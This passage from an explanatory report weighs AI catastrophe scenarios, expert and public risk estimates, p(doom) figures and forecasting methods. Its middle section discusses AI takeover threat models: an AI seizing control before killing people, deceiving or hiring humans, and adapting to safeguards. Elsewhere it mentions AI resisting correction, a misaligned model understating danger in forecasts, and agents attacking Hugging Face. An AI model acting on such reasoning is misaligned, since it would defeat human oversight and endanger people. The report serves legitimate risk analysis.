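| Where it normally stops | Recovery | Recovery | Spread, at the borders of other nuclear powers |
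| What would make it permanent | Employers never need people again | Something hunts the survivors, or they die out later | The regime covers the world and can replace everything it depends on |

A depression leaves workers and factories in place, so output can recover. US output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 but was above its 1929 level by 1936. Unemployment remained high for years. If output recovered after an AI depression but most people's jobs did not, the result would be gradual disempowerment. Evidence of this would come from whether employers hired people again once sales picked up, rather than from how far share prices or spending had fallen.

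The number of people who survive a pandemic depends on how many catch the disease as well as how deadly it is. If a share *r* of *N* people catch it and a share *m* of those die, *N*(1 − *rm*) survive. With eight billion people, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive. One that infected 99.9% of people and killed all of them would leave eight million.

People who recovered from the near-universal infection would be scattered at random, about a thousand in a city of ten million and one in a town of ten thousand. Many would be alone, and some would be children. People who escaped infection would mostly live together on islands or in remote settlements, with neighbors, tools and some way of getting food. RAND's total of 800,000 may therefore overstate humanity's chances if all of them are lone survivors, and a much smaller number of people in intact communities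 might do better.

Survivors might not rebuild civilization, but history gives some reason to expect that they would. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years. The population took well over a century to recover, but farming, towns and governments carried on. No society has lost 99.99% of its people, so the Black Death is limited evidence about a loss that large. But the whole world had perhaps several million people when farming began, and they started without the books, metal and domesticated crops that survivors of a pandemic would inherit. Those survivors might need thousands of years to rebuild an industrial society, which would be a terrible loss but not an irreversible collapse.

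A virus also can't search for people who are hiding from it. Human attackers could, but they could catch the disease and would depend on the society they were destroying. A pandemic would therefore leave survivors unless something that doesn't get sick or need human help pursued them.

A dictatorship doesn't have to reach isolated islands and villages to control the world's future, since people there can survive without having any say in it. Rival nuclear powers are the harder barrier. A regime that controls only one country, however cruel, leaves everyone else free to shape the future and perhaps one day help its subjects.

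Even a regime that took over the whole world might not last forever. The Sienickis point out that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. In 1985 the Communist Party had ruled Russia for 68 years and had survived famine, invasion and the death of several leaders, but it lost power six years later. The case for a permanent dictatorship therefore depends on loyal machines that need no human workers, not on how long a regime has lasted.

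### An enemy that keeps acting

The main objection to RAND's reassurance, and to the list of barriers in general, is that a superintelligent adversary, unlike a depression or a pathogen, would see which barriers had held and plan ways to overcome them.

Shortly after RAND's report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. On this view, an AI with that kind of control could take as long as it liked and use any method, including making some people kill others.

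The Dutch example is good evidence that a conqueror needn't kill many people, although Germany already had an army in the country and an AI would have to obtain one somehow. The occupation ended after five years because other countries went on fighting, so the example is poor evidence that conquest is permanent. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, however, and any resistance would have to come from people already under its control.

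The objection also changes how to combine the odds. Suppose a disaster must get past four barriers that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But an AI that can beat one barrier can probably beat others. If each of the other three fails eight times in ten once the first has failed, all four will fail about once in 20 attempts. These numbers are invented too, but they show why many safeguards may provide much less protection against an intelligent opponent than against an accident.

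Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Stockfish, which they also make in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* from If Anyone Builds It, applies to methods that nobody has listed. A committee listing the ways to destroy a city in 1900 would have missed the atomic bomb. RAND's list of three routes could be incomplete in the same way.

An unknown weapon would still have to obey physical laws, reach every inhabited place and be possible to build. One commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly wrote that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools and that its critics should name a strategy it could use. The Observatory argues that an AI could hire or deceive people where RAND assumes it would need capable robots. That seems right for the early steps, but hired people are a less plausible way to complete an extinction,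 because they would eventually realize that they would be killed too.

People who take an AI takeover seriously also disagree about how many people it would kill. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but whether this would lead to extinction is "more controversial". In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects large numbers of deaths but says literal extinction "seems unlikely". Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

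Levin disagrees in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expecting either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. Most of humanity would die passively while machines built over the land only if people lost nearly all their power almost at once. If Levin is right, an AI that began to harm people on a large scale would have a strong reason to finish quickly.

Greenblatt doubts that this disagreement should much affect what people do now, even if one side puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10% and the other at 90%. That makes sense for anyone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, because a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived. It makes less sense for someone deciding whether to build refuges or store seeds, which would help against a pandemic but probably not against an AI that was looking for them.

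### How much of this anyone can test

The Existential Risk Observatory concedes that calculations can do little to prove or disprove its scenario. As with the Sable story, blocking one route doesn't count against the argument, so the argument is hard to learn from.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the related argument against Yudkowsky and Soares that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They are mainly disputing the claim that AI trained by current methods will develop alien motives, not claims about how it might kill people. They have an interest in the outcome, since their company builds AI. But their criticism applies at least as well to claims about weapons nobody has thought of.

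They also doubt that humanity would get only one chance. They write that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it can resist people in some circumstances but not defeat them, and its failures at that stage would provide evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument that safety methods that work on weak systems must then work the first time on one strong enough to win. If so, a failure at that point would come too late for anyone to learn from it.

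The argument is hard to test because no superintelligence with hostile aims exists to be measured, whereas astronomers could track the asteroid YR4. It could still be true, and it is strong enough to rule out complacency based on a list of three weapons, but it can't by itself support a high probability of extinction.

Researchers can now measure some of the earlier steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes replacing the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones: how often people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, how often their response then works, and how often they restore essential services after a specified disruption. The results would apply only to the systems and conditions tested, so recovery from a local blackout wouldn't give the odds of recovery from a worldwide one.

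Exercises with people can also reveal weak barriers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan before the crisis began. An exercise can reveal that no such plan exists, but it can't show that the plan would defeat a superintelligence.

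RAND's requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers may be the easiest of the four to test safely. Researchers could see how long AI and robots can keep a small power plant and its spare-parts workshop running without human help. If the machines stopped within weeks, an AI that depended on them couldn't expect to survive long after killing everyone.

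## How likely experts and the public think each scenario is

In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated the odds of 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, but that is a very different event from the catastrophic harm the experts assessed.

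### The Delphi study

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of that outcome. The published figures are averages.

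Experts gave estimates for two possible futures. In the business-as-usual case, governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks. In the mitigation case, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't describe those efforts in detail, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The 24 risks include biased decisions, fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the risks closest to the scenarios in public debate.

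| Risk in the study | Closest scenario | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying | AI takeover, or an attack by people | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Pandemic, war or infrastructure attack | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Seizure of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | AI takeover | About 17% | 9% |
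| Competitive dynamics | A race that makes other scenarios more likely | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Economic collapse | 11% or more | 11% |

The study's closest category to gradual disempowerment is loss of human agency. Experts gave this risk, like every other in the study, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with mitigation.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is far below extinction. Harm qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Extinction would cause more than 8,000 times as many deaths as the million needed to qualify. The financial threshold is about a third of 1% of annual US output, so a recession much milder than the one in Citrini's memo would exceed it.

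Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. A figure of 21% therefore doesn't show whether the experts were thinking of a pandemic or an expensive series of hacks.

Adding the percentages would also be a mistake. The top three total about 60%, but they overlap, because a virus that terrorists made with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

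The experts may also be more worried than most. They rated only risks within their own specialties, so 34 to 163 people rated each one, and some had volunteered. They disagreed most about the worst outcomes. For example, some considered misalignment implausible with current AI, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". However, some experts might give higher figures now, since the last round ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

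### What people mean by p(doom)

Well-known people's estimates of p(doom) usually concern something worse than a million deaths, but they don't all concern the same thing.

| Person | Estimate | Meaning of "doom" | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | Not specified | None given |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Extinction or a "catastrophic outcome", depending on the report | The next few decades, in one report |
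| LeCun | No number, but much less likely than nuclear war | Not specified | None given |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Not specified | None given |

Hinton gave his August figure in a CNN interview, where he said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. In September the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his reply that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

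Amodei's 25% estimate predates the 2026 debate, and its meaning has changed as people repeated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) calls it the chance of human extinction in the next few decades. Axios gives his range as 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, which people might survive.

LeCun says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His comparison doesn't give a probability, because experts also disagree about the chance of nuclear war. At the other extreme, AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios, which doesn't say what he counts as doom or by when. Growiec and Prettner place him near 100% and note that such figures typically refer to extinction during this century.

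One person's estimate can vary greatly depending on how the catastrophe is defined. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That warning included no probability or estimate of how many people would die.

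Harford's main objection is that nobody can score these forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts accountable by setting a precise outcome and a deadline, then checking who was right. Nobody will be left to check if humanity goes extinct, and survival would be very weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, another gives it 0.1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives the ten years, you should trust the second forecaster only slightly more, at about 53% to 47%.

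A probability estimate may not help people prepare, either, because a p(doom) of 10% doesn't specify which disaster to prepare for. Harford describes planners at a mainframe company who similarly forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it.

### What forecasting panels expect

Forecasting panels give every participant the same definition and dates. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results. In the survey, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, within five years. The institute also runs a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook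 (AIRO), that shows four leading AI models' answers to a nearly identical question.

The table gives the median chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
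| AI models on AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress here means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely as in the slow case, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. They also attribute about two thirds of this century's total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Much of the disagreement about risk therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

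These numbers are far lower than those in the Delphi study, partly because the event is at least 800 times as deadly as the Delphi minimum. They are also medians, while the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise considerably. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%.

These differences don't explain everything. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050, with about a quarter of that risk falling before 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by then. That is less than the Delphi experts gave to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold.

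One possible reason is that LEAP asked about a single event, while Delphi experts could have counted damage that builds up over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP experts expect $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. At that pace, five years of fraud and hacking would pass $100 billion without any dramatic event, though AI wouldn't be responsible for all of it. The Delphi results are best read as a ranking of serious harms rather than the odds of a historic disaster.

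If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in LEAP sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This bears on the seizure of power, but it is not a forecast of a permanent world dictatorship. There is no comparable figure for economic collapse, because the economists' forecasts of growth and employment don't give the chance of a depression.

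### How much to trust the forecasters

AI models have a good record on ordinary forecasting questions, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to less conventional questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are highly unconventional. The models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. A misaligned model might have a reason to play down the danger, but the models' median for 2050 is three times the human experts'.

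Human forecasters already disagreed before the recent progress in AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament on risks from all causes. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, with experts at about 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

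In a 2023 follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer on bad outcomes over the next thousand years, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

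Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a good reason to discount low estimates of risk that assume slow progress. It is a much weaker reason to discount low estimates from people who expect rapid progress but think humans will stay in control.

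On the prediction site Metaculus, the average estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that this estimate is probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival won't be alive to lose points.

### Building an estimate step by step

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) down into four questions, each of which assumes a particular answer to the ones before it:

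- How likely is transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, to arrive within the chosen period? (*p*₁)
- If it arrives, how likely is it to take over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere? (*p*₂)
- If it takes over, how likely is it to be misaligned? (*p*₃)
- If it is aligned at first, how likely is it to resist correction when its aims later turn out to be harmful? (*p*₄)

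An AI that took over with good intentions might, for example, cause pollution whose dangers nobody understood at the time. If it then refused to change course, people would be as badly off as if it had been misaligned from the beginning. There are therefore two routes to doom:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Someone with no idea of the answers might say 50% to all four questions. The route through initial misalignment would then have a probability of 12.5% and the route through later failure 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

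Small disagreements on individual questions can multiply into a large disagreement about p(doom). Ana and Ben are two imaginary forecasters. Ana thinks transformative AI is 80% likely to arrive and 50% likely to take over if it does, and she answers 30% to both of the remaining questions. Her p(doom) is about 20%. Ben answers the same four questions with 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The table changes Ana's answers to Ben's one at a time.

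| Change | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Ana's original answers | 20.4% |
| Arrival falls from 80% to 50% | 12.8% |
| Takeover falls from 50% to 20% | 5.1% |
| Misalignment falls from 30% to 10% | 3.7% |
| Resistance to correction falls from 30% to 10% | 1.9% |

Ana's total is more than ten times Ben's, although they differ by at most 30 percentage points on each question. In public, she would sound like someone warning of disaster and he like a skeptic.

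People can also reach the same total for different reasons. In Growiec and Prettner's second set of answers, transformative AI is certain to arrive but only 30% likely to take over, which again gives a total of about 20%. If such an AI did arrive, someone who gave these answers would keep the same estimate, but the person who answered 50% to everything would double theirs to about 38%. Anyone who quotes a p(doom) should therefore say whether it assumes that very powerful AI will be built.

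Growiec and Prettner themselves chose the sets of answers that match well-known people's published estimates. They know of no survey that has asked experts for all four answers. The formula makes it easier to see which answers people disagree on, but it can't make those answers more reliable.

It also leaves out much of what people fear, including accidents, deliberate misuse by humans and economic collapse. It can include gradual disempowerment, because a takeover in this model may happen through people voluntarily handing over decisions. The formula treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as the same result. Estimating the risk of extinction alone would also require the probability that the AI could and would kill everyone, which RAND found would be very hard to do. If that probability were 20%, Ana's 20% risk of doom would become a 4% risk of extinction.

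### What the public thinks

In polls, about a quarter to nearly three quarters of Americans take the threat to human survival seriously, depending on the question.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between May 29 and June 3 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

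| Poll | Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | Is AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity? | 53% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Are you concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% |

The September warnings from AI researchers may have raised Quinnipiac's figure, but they can't explain why the oldest poll found almost twice as many believers as The Argument did. The wording of the questions probably matters more. People make a prediction when asked if extinction is "likely" but report a feeling when asked if they are "concerned", so someone who thinks it has a 5% chance could honestly call it unlikely and still be very concerned. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easier to agree with than "will destroy".

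People give more cautious answers when asked for a number. In LEAP's survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is too low for such a comparatively small event if most people literally believe that AI will probably destroy humanity, unless they expect the destruction to come after 2050. Experts' answers were also inconsistent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI, even though specifying a cause can't make an outcome more likely.

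Headlines may exaggerate public fear. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents in a poll warned of a "moderate risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out the same day, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), about a Politico poll, followed two days later. All three articles seem to describe the same survey, but people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified.

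YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to a repeated poll question. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The increase was therefore not a general reaction to more capable AI.

Few polls ask people to compare scenarios, but Quinnipiac found that more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%). The Delphi experts leaned the same way. When they chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%. Job loss is a more familiar worry. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of respondents feared it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found concern about AI taking jobs, though people can fear job loss without expecting the economy to collapse.

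Believing in a danger doesn't necessarily make it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. 6% of voters did name AI, and by subtraction, about 2% both named it and expected extinction. Most voters who prioritized AI therefore had other reasons.

The phrase "don't care" in the headline is too strong, because voters could choose only two issues, and someone who expects a disaster in 2060 may still put this year's rent first. People also want action on AI safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace of AI, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Lakshya Jain, who directs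 political data at The Argument, thinks priorities could change quickly after a real crisis. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly American voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.
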